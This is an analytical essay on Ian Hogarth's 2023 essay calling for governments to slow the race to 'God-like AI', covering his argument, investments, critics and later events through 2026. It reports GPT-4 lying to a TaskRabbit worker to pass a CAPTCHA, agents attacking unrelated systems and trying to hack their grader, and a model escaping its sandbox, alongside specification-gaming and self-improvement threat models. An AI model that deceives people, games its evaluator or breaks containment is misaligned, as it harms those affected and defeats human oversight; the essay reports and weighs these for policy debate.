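# Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI": its argument, its proposals and the responses

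## The essay, its author and the month it appeared

The British technology investor Ian Hogarth published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* online in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023, and it was the cover essay of the newspaper's magazine that weekend. Hogarth (2023) argued that a few private companies were competing to build artificial general intelligence that might escape human control, without knowing how to make it safe, and that governments should step in. According to the essay's subtitle, he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and was worried by what he had seen.

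Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Hogarth uses the usual one, a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task humans can. He thinks the acronym understates the technology, so he calls it "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2023, for example, it was used to make a chatbot decline to answer when a user asked how to self-harm.

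Compute is the processing power that goes into training a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. By Hogarth's reckoning the compute behind the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a repost that kept one of the essay's tables, has the figures at either end: 10¹⁶ in 2012 and 10²⁴ in 2022. Over the same decade the training data went from 150 gigabytes of labelled images to 45,000 gigabytes, which Hogarth calls the entire internet. (That is loose, since 45,000 gigabytes would fit on a few hard drives. The unit is off too. Hogarth labels the compute figures FLOPS, operations *per second*, which is how engineers rate the speed of a supercomputer. A training run uses up a total, as a car journey uses litres of petrol and not litres per hour.)

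### From "AI Nationalism" to the Financial Times

Hogarth came to AI as an engineer, building his first robot as a Cambridge undergraduate in 2002. He specialised in computer vision, and in 2005 he made a system that learned to label breast-cancer biopsy images. After university he co-founded the music-technology start-up Songkick. As chief executive he took it to 12 million monthly users, according to *Ian Hogarth*, his speaker biography for the Finnish technology conference Slush. He and his partners sold the company in 2017. He began backing AI companies in 2014 and launched the venture capital fund Plural in 2021. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he had also co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. His co-author was Nathan Benaich, another investor.

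Hogarth had already written about the politics of AI in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that machine learning would set off an arms race between states, which would protect their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers and perhaps bring AGI closer. He thought this dangerous, but he wanted smaller countries to adopt such policies for a while, and he asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, back from Google. He expected AI to become a global public good only after such a period, under a non-profit body somewhere between Wikipedia and the UN.

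Hogarth's goal barely changed between 2018 and 2023, but his fears did. In 2018 he worried mostly about lost jobs, new weapons and economic dependence on America or China, and he could still ask what would happen if Britain spent an amount closer to its £45 billion defence budget on AI, instead of about £500 million over several years. By 2023 he saw companies as the main competitors, human extinction as a possible outcome and more money as part of the problem. OpenAI is the clearest example of the shift. In 2018 Hogarth described it as a step towards the public-good model because it was a non-profit. It became for-profit in 2019, and in the later essay it is one of the two companies that define the race.

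### Spring 2023

After OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, became widely available in November 2022, a surge of capital and talent went into AGI research. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, which became known as the pause letter, asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,800 people had signed it by the time Hogarth described it, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the scientist Gary Marcus. Hogarth also signed, and saw the letter as a first step that would allow time for safety work.

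Some of the letter's signatures soon turned out to be fake, and some researchers whose work it cited said they disagreed with it. The fake names embarrassed the organisers but have no bearing on whether a pause was wise. The researchers' disagreement is more serious, because the letter used their findings as evidence.

The field's most decorated researchers also disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work that underlies modern AI. Bengio signed the letter, and LeCun mocked it on Twitter. Hinton was somewhere between them, and had just told CBS News that human extinction caused by a misaligned AI was "not inconceivable". Hogarth attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about how soon AGI would arrive and whether it would be God-like or merely human-level. That explanation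 fits the three prizewinners fairly well, but it fits less well for the researchers who called the whole danger hype, since part of their complaint was about which harms regulators should be working on now.

### The course of the argument

Hogarth opens at a London dinner party, where a researcher tells him that AGI could arrive at any time. He goes home angry that a few companies are making decisions about it without democratic oversight. He then explains how AI systems grew, describes the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, and asks why people who speak openly of catastrophe carry on with the work. He describes two paths to disaster, one that already harms particular groups and one that could reach everyone. He says that alignment is unsolved and that too few people work on it. After covering the dispute over the pause letter, he proposes that governments treat God-like AI as they treat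 risky experiments on viruses, and narrowly useful AI as they treat new drugs. This leads to the Island, a thought experiment in which one secure site is the only legal place to attempt God-like AI, with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as the precedent. He closes by discussing his own investments, advising officials to hold hearings and put the laboratory heads under oath, and advising laboratory staff to question their leaders. He also warns that an AI able to improve itself without human help may come before anyone has acted.

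Just before that close, Hogarth writes about his younger sister Rosemary, a doctor who learned in 2012 that she had an aggressive brain tumour with no known cure. She worked for as long as she could, while the family hoped a new treatment might come in time. She died in 2015. "I understand why people want to believe," Hogarth writes of those who expect a superhuman intelligence to cure cancer, end poverty and fix the climate.

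This is a real concession, and unusual in a call to slow down. The best argument for speed is that every year of delay loses lives that faster science would have saved, and Hogarth grants its force as somebody who would have wanted the cure. He replies in a single sentence that the risks of going on without proper governance are too high, and he doesn't try to weigh the two sides. He could have given a better answer from his own proposals. His drug-style rules would let narrow AI continue, and that category plausibly includes AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he praises earlier in the essay. A good part of the medical progress might therefore survive the slowdown. How much depends on whether the hard diseases need general intelligence or just very good tools, which the essay doesn't discuss.

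### A shareholder's warning

Hogarth wrote that he was an angel investor, someone who puts personal money into young companies, in Anthropic and in Helsing, a European maker of military AI. His stake in Anthropic was awkward because he judged the company to be "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI, even though he credited it with having 42 per cent of its team on alignment in 2021. He said he would keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety or built narrowly useful AI, but could no longer invest in those that added to the race. He did not say he would sell his Anthropic shares. He also wanted governments to regulate the leading laboratories heavily and turn them into something like CERN.

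Hogarth's stake in AI can be seen as a source of knowledge. He knew many of the people at the frontier, and he reports that many of them privately admitted they had no way yet to slow down and coordinate. He had also tried to persuade other investors to fund alignment and found it difficult. This second account is probably the more valuable, because investors see at first hand where venture money goes. Readers have to take the rest on trust, since he doesn't name the researcher at the dinner or the leaders who confided in him. Owning shares in an AI laboratory also doesn't make someone a good judge of how near AGI is.

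Hogarth's start-up investments are a more likely conflict of interest than his stake in Anthropic. His plan would bring strict rules for general systems, lighter ones for narrow AI and new demand for safety tools, all of which would suit the start-ups he said he would keep funding. A shareholder in a leading laboratory might also like rules that keep newcomers out, but the CERN-like body Hogarth proposed would remove the profit motive, and presumably most of the value of an Anthropic share with it.

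In June 2023 Hogarth became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four of his investments that fell directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Conjecture did alignment research, Lakera sold security for language models, and Stability AI was known for its image generator. He probably already owned all four in April. If so, the essay named one company he had invested in, and two of the other three stood to gain from greater concern about AI safety. He has since sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at June 2023 prices, giving up any later rise in their value, and has arranged to take no personal gain from Stability AI. The shares may have influenced him in April, but he did not profit from the alarm that followed. However,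 the sale was a condition of the government post, and he had not announced any plan to sell in the essay.

A 2024 investment was a harder test of Hogarth's promise about future investments. Sifted's *Plural backs Oriole Networks in £17.5m round to develop tech* (2024) reported that he had become a director of Oriole, a London start-up, that August. Kahn (2024), in *Investors pour into photonics startups to stop data centers from hogging energy*, confirmed that he had led the investment for Plural. Oriole wants to use light to connect the chips in AI data centres. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging data, which may pass through as many as nine switches between one chip and another. For the largest models, waiting for data in transit can take up to 90 per cent of the training time. Oriole's design would link every chip in a cluster to every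 other and remove the electrical switches.

Hogarth wrote in *Why we invested in Oriole* that the network could train a model like GPT-4 ten times faster, or with fewer chips. If nine-tenths of the training time is waiting, removing all the waiting makes training ten times faster, so Oriole's own upper figure of a hundred times must rest on something more. He gave two motives for investing. The network would use a fraction of the power of present ones, which mattered to him because of the climate, and he wanted a British company to have a leading role in AI hardware.

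Read narrowly, the investment in Oriole did not break the promise, because Oriole trains no models. But it is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the promise. In 2023 Hogarth explained the danger by saying that these systems grow more powerful with every increase in compute and data. A device that gets ten times as much training out of the same chips has the same effect as adding compute. The climate motive looks sincere and is consistent with Plural's investments in fusion power and carbon removal, but it doesn't answer this objection, since a laboratory can put the energy it saves on each run into a bigger one.

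### First readers

Much of the early praise came from people close to Hogarth. Upcarta, a website that gathers recommendations, has copies of two posts from the day of publication. In one, Matt Clifford, a British entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, called Hogarth one of the smartest and wisest people he knew. Clifford had already described Hogarth's earlier essay "AI Nationalism" as superb in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, and Hogarth thanks him for his help at the top of that essay. (Clifford later took a job at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he gave up the agency's chair in September 2026, after a member of parliament raised a conflict of interest.) The other post came from Rainer Kattel, a scholar of innovation policy at University College London, where Hogarth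 was a visiting professor. Kattel found the case for a "CERN for AI" very convincing. His post is the more useful evidence of the two because he endorsed a particular proposal and not just its author.

Further from that circle, Longreads, which recommends long journalism, picked the essay the next day, calling it "insightful — but also terrifying" and remarking on how personal it was. In May Hogarth took the argument to a left-wing audience on Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth*. The programme page lists automation and lost jobs alongside the fear of a machine that can augment its own intelligence. It also covers a subject the essay had hardly touched: whether capitalism makes the risks worse, and whether AI might work better under another economic system.

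A later newspaper column, which Today in the Markets reposted, discussed both the hearings under oath and the CERN-like agency, arguing that the agency would remove the dangers of a race between private companies. The columnist considered these radical approaches to long-term challenges and thought them worth debating. For immediate challenges, the columnist said regulators should enforce existing human rights, privacy, data and competition rules and consider how to update them.

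## What "God-like AI" means, and the objection that it is hype

Hogarth offers "God-like AI" as a plainer name for AGI, but he defines the two differently. He defines AGI as a system that can do whatever humans can do, and God-like AI as a superintelligent system that develops by itself and can transform the world. A system that matched competent people at every job, but did no better, would be an AGI but not God-like AI. The venture capitalist Hussein Kanji made the same point, remarking that AGI sounds more human-like than god-like.

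The difference between AGI and "God-like AI" matters because all of Hogarth's evidence about timing concerns AGI. The researcher at the dinner party was answering a question about AGI, and so were the experts whose estimates range from a decade to half a century or more. Because Hogarth renames AGI "God-like AI", a reader can easily take their answers as predictions of when a machine beyond human control will arrive. Hogarth never says how long after AGI such a machine might follow, or why it must follow at all.

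In 1964 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an ultra-intelligent machine could design a still more intelligent one and trigger an "intelligence explosion". This is the best-known reason to expect God-like AI, and *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, the newspaper column that took up Hogarth's idea of hearings under oath, begins with it. By Hogarth's definition, an AGI can do AI research because humans can, and its owner can run thousands of copies day and night. If the copies design a better researcher, which then designs a better one still, the result might in time deserve to be called God-like.

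What would happen after an AI began improving itself is an empirical question. Each improvement might make the next one easier or harder. Copies of the AI might have to wait for chips or slow experiments, and their intelligence may or may not give them much power over the outside world. Hogarth makes the self-improvement argument only in his last paragraph, where he predicts that someone will cut humans out of the process and create an AI "capable of infinite self-improvement". He gives no reason to think the improvement would be infinite, but he doesn't need that claim, because improvement much faster than people could follow would be worrying enough.

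A year later the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, compared arguments of this kind to Anselm's medieval proof of God. Evans wrote that defining God as something that exists proves that God exists but persuades nobody. In the same way, people can define AGI as the equal of humans in every respect, presume that more compute would make it far more intelligent and that it could break out of any controls, and then conclude that it is dangerous. Evans thinks we don't know what general intelligence in a machine would be like. It might be a hundred times more intelligent than a person, or faster but no more intelligent, or useful but no cleverer than a dog.

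Evans was not writing about Hogarth, and his comparison only partly fits Hogarth's essay. Hogarth says that God-like AI does not exist yet and claims only that it *could* escape control. He makes a smaller mistake that is easier to miss. He defines "God-like AI" as superintelligent and autonomous, then uses the term where his evidence is about AGI. Evans also does not show that the danger is unreal. He expects AI to turn into "just" more software, as earlier waves did, but he admits that this is only the answer he prefers.

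### Two paths to disaster

For his picture of the danger Hogarth borrows from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2021 Reith lecture, part of an annual BBC series, Russell imagined the United Nations asking an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The officials know that a badly specified objective is risky, so they require any by-products to be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AI devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, and the chemical reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. "We all die slowly and painfully," Russell concluded. (A quarter is probably too little. It would leave people at sea level with roughly the oxygen that people in Bogotá breathe now. A larger fraction would rescue the example.)

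The machine in this story does what the officials asked, without malice or error, but they forgot to include the air in their conditions. Every list of conditions leaves something out, and a system that searches hard enough for a way to satisfy the list may well use up whatever it omits.

The accident could also happen with a system far less capable than a God-like AI. A system that was brilliant at chemistry, but couldn't improve itself or control any machinery, would be enough if people trusted its answer and released the catalyst. This weakens an objection from one of the few direct replies to the essay. The blogger kai1527427, who had invested in one AI start-up, argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that somebody must connect the computer to the equipment, and that this person is responsible for whatever follows. That is right about blame, but it doesn't make the accident less likely,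 because the officials in Russell's example act in good faith and have already guarded against the dangers they thought of. Superintelligence matters more to Russell's further claim that a wrong objective creates "a conflict that we are bound to lose", since people could at least hope to outwit a machine that was only good at chemistry.

Hogarth calls this one of "two paths to disaster", the one that could rapidly affect all life on Earth. On the other path, AI is already harming particular groups of people. A Belgian man had recently died by suicide after conversations with a convincingly human chatbot. When Replika, a company that sells chatbots for "intimate" conversation, altered its programs, some users felt distress and loss, and one compared the change to a best friend's brain injury. Software could also copy a person's voice and face, which made scams and misinformation easier.

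These are real harms, but for the most part his critics cared more about others. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, an expanding surveillance dragnet, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. People suffer these harms without choosing to use an AI product. Hogarth mentions bias only when he summarises what the other side believes.

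### The objection from AI ethics

Hogarth answers an objection made two weeks before his essay. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. It was published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded in 2021 after Google dismissed her. The pause letter had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models, informally titled "Stochastic Parrots", in its support. The four women wrote about imagined "powerful digital minds", and Hogarth changed this to "God-like AI" in his summary. None of them seems to have replied to the essay.

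They start by claiming that the apocalypse is a misleading fantasy. Inflated language about automated systems, they wrote, "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the text (reproduced in Axbom, 2023, *I also urge you to read this just-published message*). Bender has since made the point more sharply on social media, arguing that warnings that software could take over the world are also advertisements for it, because anything able to do that must be amazing.

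Hogarth reports the four as saying that companies use the hype to attract attention and capital. Their emphasis was slightly different in the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, where they attributed the race to "decisions driven by the profit motive". Others linked the hype to fundraising more directly. The philosopher Émile Torres told Popular Science, in *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that enthusiasts had promoted AGI as a "messianic" technology, billionaires had bought into it, companies had started building it, and the same enthusiasts had then panicked at the speed. The AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, regards claims about AGI's transformative power as central to the companies' pitch to investors.

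The critics are probably right that such claims help companies raise money, but the claims could still be true. Companies can also benefit from denying the danger. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, dismissed talk of AGI as being "about creating God", and Fortune noted that he also wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his scepticism. Hogarth's essay would be an odd sales pitch, since he wanted governments to outlaw private attempts to build God-like AI.

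Gebru's complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. Talk of models that think for themselves, she said in May 2023, "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". Fortune (2023) reported that she thought this let companies blame the super-powerful tool when something went wrong. On this view, such talk makes the builders look like the creators of a god while excusing them for what it does. Hogarth does flatter them, calling Demis Hassabis of DeepMind "a remarkable person" and the people at the frontier "gifted", but he doesn't excuse them. He names their companies and wants their leaders to testify under oath.

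The most practical part of the objection is that talk of God-like AI draws regulators away from present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quoted DAIR's demands that companies disclose their training data and model design, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produce.

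Hogarth replies that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive" and overlap in important ways. He wants governments to tackle both at once, which he thinks should be possible given the billions of dollars going into AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Risks*, an essay written with Nathan Sanders, agreed that a civilisation can work on more than one problem at a time, although he had little patience with what he called the doomsayers. Hogarth's reply is sound but incomplete. The critics were worried about a shortage of attention from legislators and journalists, which the money going into AI doesn't relieve.

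John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, suggested in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* that the two camps were mostly arguing about different things. People worried about safety tend to see the technology as the source of the problem and look for a technical solution, while the ethicists look at the society and economy around it. Hogarth doesn't fit fully into either camp. He fears the technology, but he blames private companies racing for money, which is close to DAIR's earlier argument.

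### "Don't attempt to build a God"

Hogarth thought he had found common ground in a recent talk by Gebru, who called trying to build AGI inherently unsafe, recommended "well-scoped, well-defined systems" and said, "Don't attempt to build a God." He commented that many alignment researchers had been arguing much the same. Gebru had been using the comparison for some time. In February 2023, two months before the essay, The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) reported that she had asked students why anyone would build an undefined system "that kind of sounds like a god".

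Hogarth and Gebru both prefer AI built for a stated purpose, and both would stop companies from pursuing AGI as they were doing in 2023. But Hogarth would let experts keep trying to build God-like AI inside one secure site and sell it once it was provably safe, while Gebru would not have them try.

Her reason is as much about engineering as politics. An engineer can test a bridge or a drug because someone has specified what it is for and the conditions it must work under, but nobody can write such a specification for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres later argued in the journal First Monday that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They also traced the ambition to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, and thought that its supporters used the language of safety to evade accountability. They would presumably object to Hogarth's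 secure site on the same grounds, since its eventual aim is still a safe God-like AI.

Gebru and Hogarth also disagree about existing products. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres hold that the quest for a "machine-god" has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". By that standard, a general chatbot is unsafe today, however far it is from superintelligence. Hogarth proposes strict rules for God-like systems and drug-style rules for narrow ones, and it isn't clear where he would put ChatGPT, which is neither. Gebru's remedy is therefore more radical than his, although she thinks the catastrophe he fears is imaginary.

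### The phrase after April 2023

In October 2023 the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil used the phrase "God-like AI" in proposals for preventing human extinction by AI. That December, Andrew Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, mocked ministers for fearing "god-like artificial intelligence", a technology that "doesn't exist and may never exist", and called such speculation "a bit like QAnon for posh people". Orlowski doesn't mention Hogarth. His best evidence concerns the British government, whose 2021 National AI Strategy dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. Two years later Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety.

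The more serious attack came in December 2025 in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork (Noema, 2025). He called the prophecy of superintelligence a "strategy for power". He argued that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build superintelligence make themselves look indispensable, and so gain investment and escape democratic control. Meanwhile, he wrote, handheld devices dictate the movements of Amazon warehouse workers, and poorly paid content moderators suffer psychological trauma. He also cited the British AI taskforce that Hogarth went on to chair, whose mandate centred on extreme risks, as a sign of where political energy was going.

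Orlowski and O'Sullivan together show that official attention moved a long way in a short time, but they don't show that this held back other regulation. Neither names a rule on bias, surveillance or working conditions that a government dropped or delayed because it was busy with superintelligence. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act covers present harms as well as risks from future systems.

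Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, criticized the concept of AGI itself in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a Journal of Cyber Policy article whose subtitle calls AGI an "illusion". He had made the case earlier in a 2024 white paper for the Internet Governance Project. He argues that extinction scenarios rest on three linked fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence like a person's, that it would have human-like goals and a wish to preserve itself, and that its superior ability to calculate would make it powerful enough to wipe out humanity.

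Most of these objections don't apply to Russell's ocean machine. It has no goals, including survival, except the one the officials gave it, and it needs to be good only at chemistry. Likewise, an intelligence explosion requires a system that is good at AI research, whether or not it can also do a nurse's job. Mueller's doubt about calculation and power is the one that counts against Hogarth, because he says almost nothing about how an AI would use its intelligence to gain control of the physical world.

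Doubts about what AI can do look weaker now. Orlowski relied on a finding that GPT-4 was wrong in 59 per cent of real clinical situations, and O'Sullivan on the long record of experts promising human-level AI in a couple of decades. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the part of Hogarth's AGI definition about new knowledge no longer seems far-fetched. They were also doing a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. But people still directed that research, and nobody had built a machine that develops by itself and transforms the world. O'Sullivan's political argument has held up better than his forecast because it concerns who decides what to build, which matters more as the systems improve.

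The step from AGI to something beyond it has meanwhile become a practical worry inside the industry. In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies signed a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" AI. They singled out systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. This is the explosion Good described, though they did not call it infinite. O'Sullivan could object that the warnings are again coming from the people building AI, but it is not obvious that employees help their companies raise money by asking governments for the means to slow them down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause.

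## The claim that companies were racing without knowing how to build safely

Hogarth never sets this argument out step by step, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading laboratories are trying to build AGI.
2. AGI may come soon and with little warning.
3. Nobody knows how to align it.
4. Competition stops any one laboratory from slowing down.
5. So governments must act.

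The first premise is easy to defend because the companies announced the aim themselves. But the four premises support the conclusion only if governments are also able to slow the work and the slowdown would prevent more harm than it caused. People who wanted AI to go faster mostly attacked that last, unstated assumption.

### How soon AGI might come

At the dinner in February 2023, Hogarth asked a guest who had made important contributions to the field how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the man replied after very little thought. Hogarth asked him whether he shouldn't warn people. Hogarth writes that the researcher was clearly grappling with the responsibility but seemed pulled along by the speed of progress.

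This answer is hard to use as a forecast because "possible" could mean a chance of one in two or one in a hundred, and no later event could have proved the man wrong. Hogarth also chose which guest to quote, so the anecdote shows only that at least one serious researcher wouldn't rule AGI out, not how many of his colleagues agreed.

A survey can. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answers, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. The even-odds date had moved thirteen years closer since their survey of 2022. So the dinner guest was at the early end of expert opinion, though not outside it. (The same researchers gave even odds of automating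 every occupation only by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the wording of the question mattered a great deal.)

Forecasts have since moved towards the guest's view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) used similar reasoning to suggest that fully self-improving AI might be less than a year away. Both call the extrapolation naive, and it rests on evidence that nobody had in 2023.

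### The compute forecast

Hogarth's main public evidence for a short wait was the growth of compute. By his figures, it had risen a hundred-million-fold in ten years, or about 6.3-fold a year. He predicted that models trained in 2024 would use "as much as 100 times the compute" of the largest models of April 2023. At 6.3-fold a year, compute would be about 23 times the April 2023 level by the end of 2024 and would reach 100 times that level around October 2025.

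His starting figure, 10¹⁶ FLOP for 2012, also looks too low. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, estimates that training AlexNet, an image-recognition model from that year, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The rise from AlexNet to his 2022 figure is two-million-fold, or 4.3-fold a year, in line with the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch finds for frontier models. At that rate, a 100-fold rise takes a little over three years.

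Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 took less than twice as much. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained largely in 2024 and released in February 2025, took roughly twenty times as much as GPT-4. Hogarth's figure was therefore about five times too high, though he gave it as an upper limit ("as much as"). Even Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in 2026, may have used only around fifty times as much compute as GPT-4, though that figure is an outsider's guess.

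The error only partly weakens his wider argument, because compute was not the only source of progress. Much of the later improvement in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A government that had watched only the size of training runs would have underestimated how much models would improve.

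### The bar exam and the TaskRabbit worker

Hogarth believed that AI systems' abilities jump sharply as the systems grow. His example was the American bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent and GPT-4 in the top 10 per cent. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), traced GPT-4's ranking to a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, he estimated, it would rank slightly below the middle.

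Percentiles also make the jump look more abrupt than it was. GPT-3.5 scored 213 points out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298. Human scores cluster in the middle, so an 85-point improvement moves a candidate ahead of most others. It was still a large gain, from a clear fail to a comfortable pass, within one generation of models.

The other prominent example came from safety tests before GPT-4's release. The model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle that keeps out bots. The worker wondered whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 told him that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

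Hogarth mentions that the testers had prompted the model to find a worker and asked it what to do next. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined the published details in June 2023 and found that a human tester had also steered the model towards TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, since it couldn't browse. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, so the test is fair evidence that the model could deceive somebody to finish a task, but poor evidence of the "power-seeking" that Hogarth lists next to deception. The same testers concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help.

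By 2026 there were stronger examples. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he warns against treating this as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

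### Whether anyone knew how to align it

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but Emil Konopinski and others on the Manhattan Project showed that this was almost impossible. Hogarth argued that nobody could do the equivalent calculation for a large language model. Engineers "grow" these models from data rather than writing their rules line by line, and learn what they can do by testing them afterwards. He regarded the alignment work of 2023 as mostly cosmetic, because it hid some bad behaviour from the public some of the time and determined users kept finding ways around it.

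This is a good argument for caution, but it gives no estimate of the danger. A model may be safe even if its developer can't prove it.

Hogarth adds that fewer than 100 people worked on alignment across the core AGI laboratories, according to the 2021 State of AI report. Alignment researchers made up 2 per cent of staff at DeepMind and about 7 per cent at OpenAI, compared with 42 per cent at Anthropic. The figures were already two years old when he wrote, left out universities and independent institutes, and depended on what each company counted as alignment. A higher percentage also doesn't mean a larger team, since 2 per cent of a thousand people is more than 42 per cent of forty. The figures do show that DeepMind and OpenAI were putting most of their effort into other work, but not that more alignment staff would have solved the problem.

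Senior people at DeepMind and OpenAI had publicly warned of the danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", though in the same interview he said he was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse. In March 2023 Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, asked whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy when nobody understood how they worked. Days later OpenAI connected GPT-4 to many outside tools.

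Unlike the dinner guest, these three spoke under their own names and against their employers' apparent commercial interest. But Leike was warning of "correlated failures", in which many businesses come to depend on the same flawed model and go wrong together, rather than predicting extinction. This resembles a banking crisis more than Russell's ocean machine. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint supports Hogarth's picture of the company more directly than anything in the essay.

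### Why no laboratory would slow down alone

Hogarth had talked to many of the leaders and found three motives for carrying on despite these beliefs. They thought that success would be hugely good for humanity and that AGI would be better under their control than anyone else's, and they wanted to be remembered. Growing investment then sped up the race. In 2012 one AGI start-up, DeepMind, raised $23 million, and by Hogarth's count at least eight organisations were raising $20 billion between them in 2023.

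The second motive is enough to produce a race even among well-meaning people. Each company would rather everyone slowed down than no one, but expects that if it slows down alone, a less careful rival will get there first. Hogarth's evidence was that many leaders had privately admitted they had no way to coordinate, and he believed they would "sincerely welcome governments stepping in".

Three years later many of them said so openly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In September Axios ran a story by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.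 Hogarth's guess about the leaders has held up well, although what they want in 2026, when AI systems are far more dangerous, doesn't prove what they wanted in 2023.

However, the premise is too strong, because one laboratory did slow down. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's later remark that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". So a serious enough scare can make a company stop for a while. A more accurate premise would be that competition makes such pauses short, rare and damaging to the company's position.

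Hogarth also asked the laboratories to coordinate more closely or even merge. Amodei points out that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally challenging and need government support. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition also "helps prevent a concentration of power". Merging the laboratories would end the race between them, but it would also remove any competitor that could restrain the merged laboratory by building something better.

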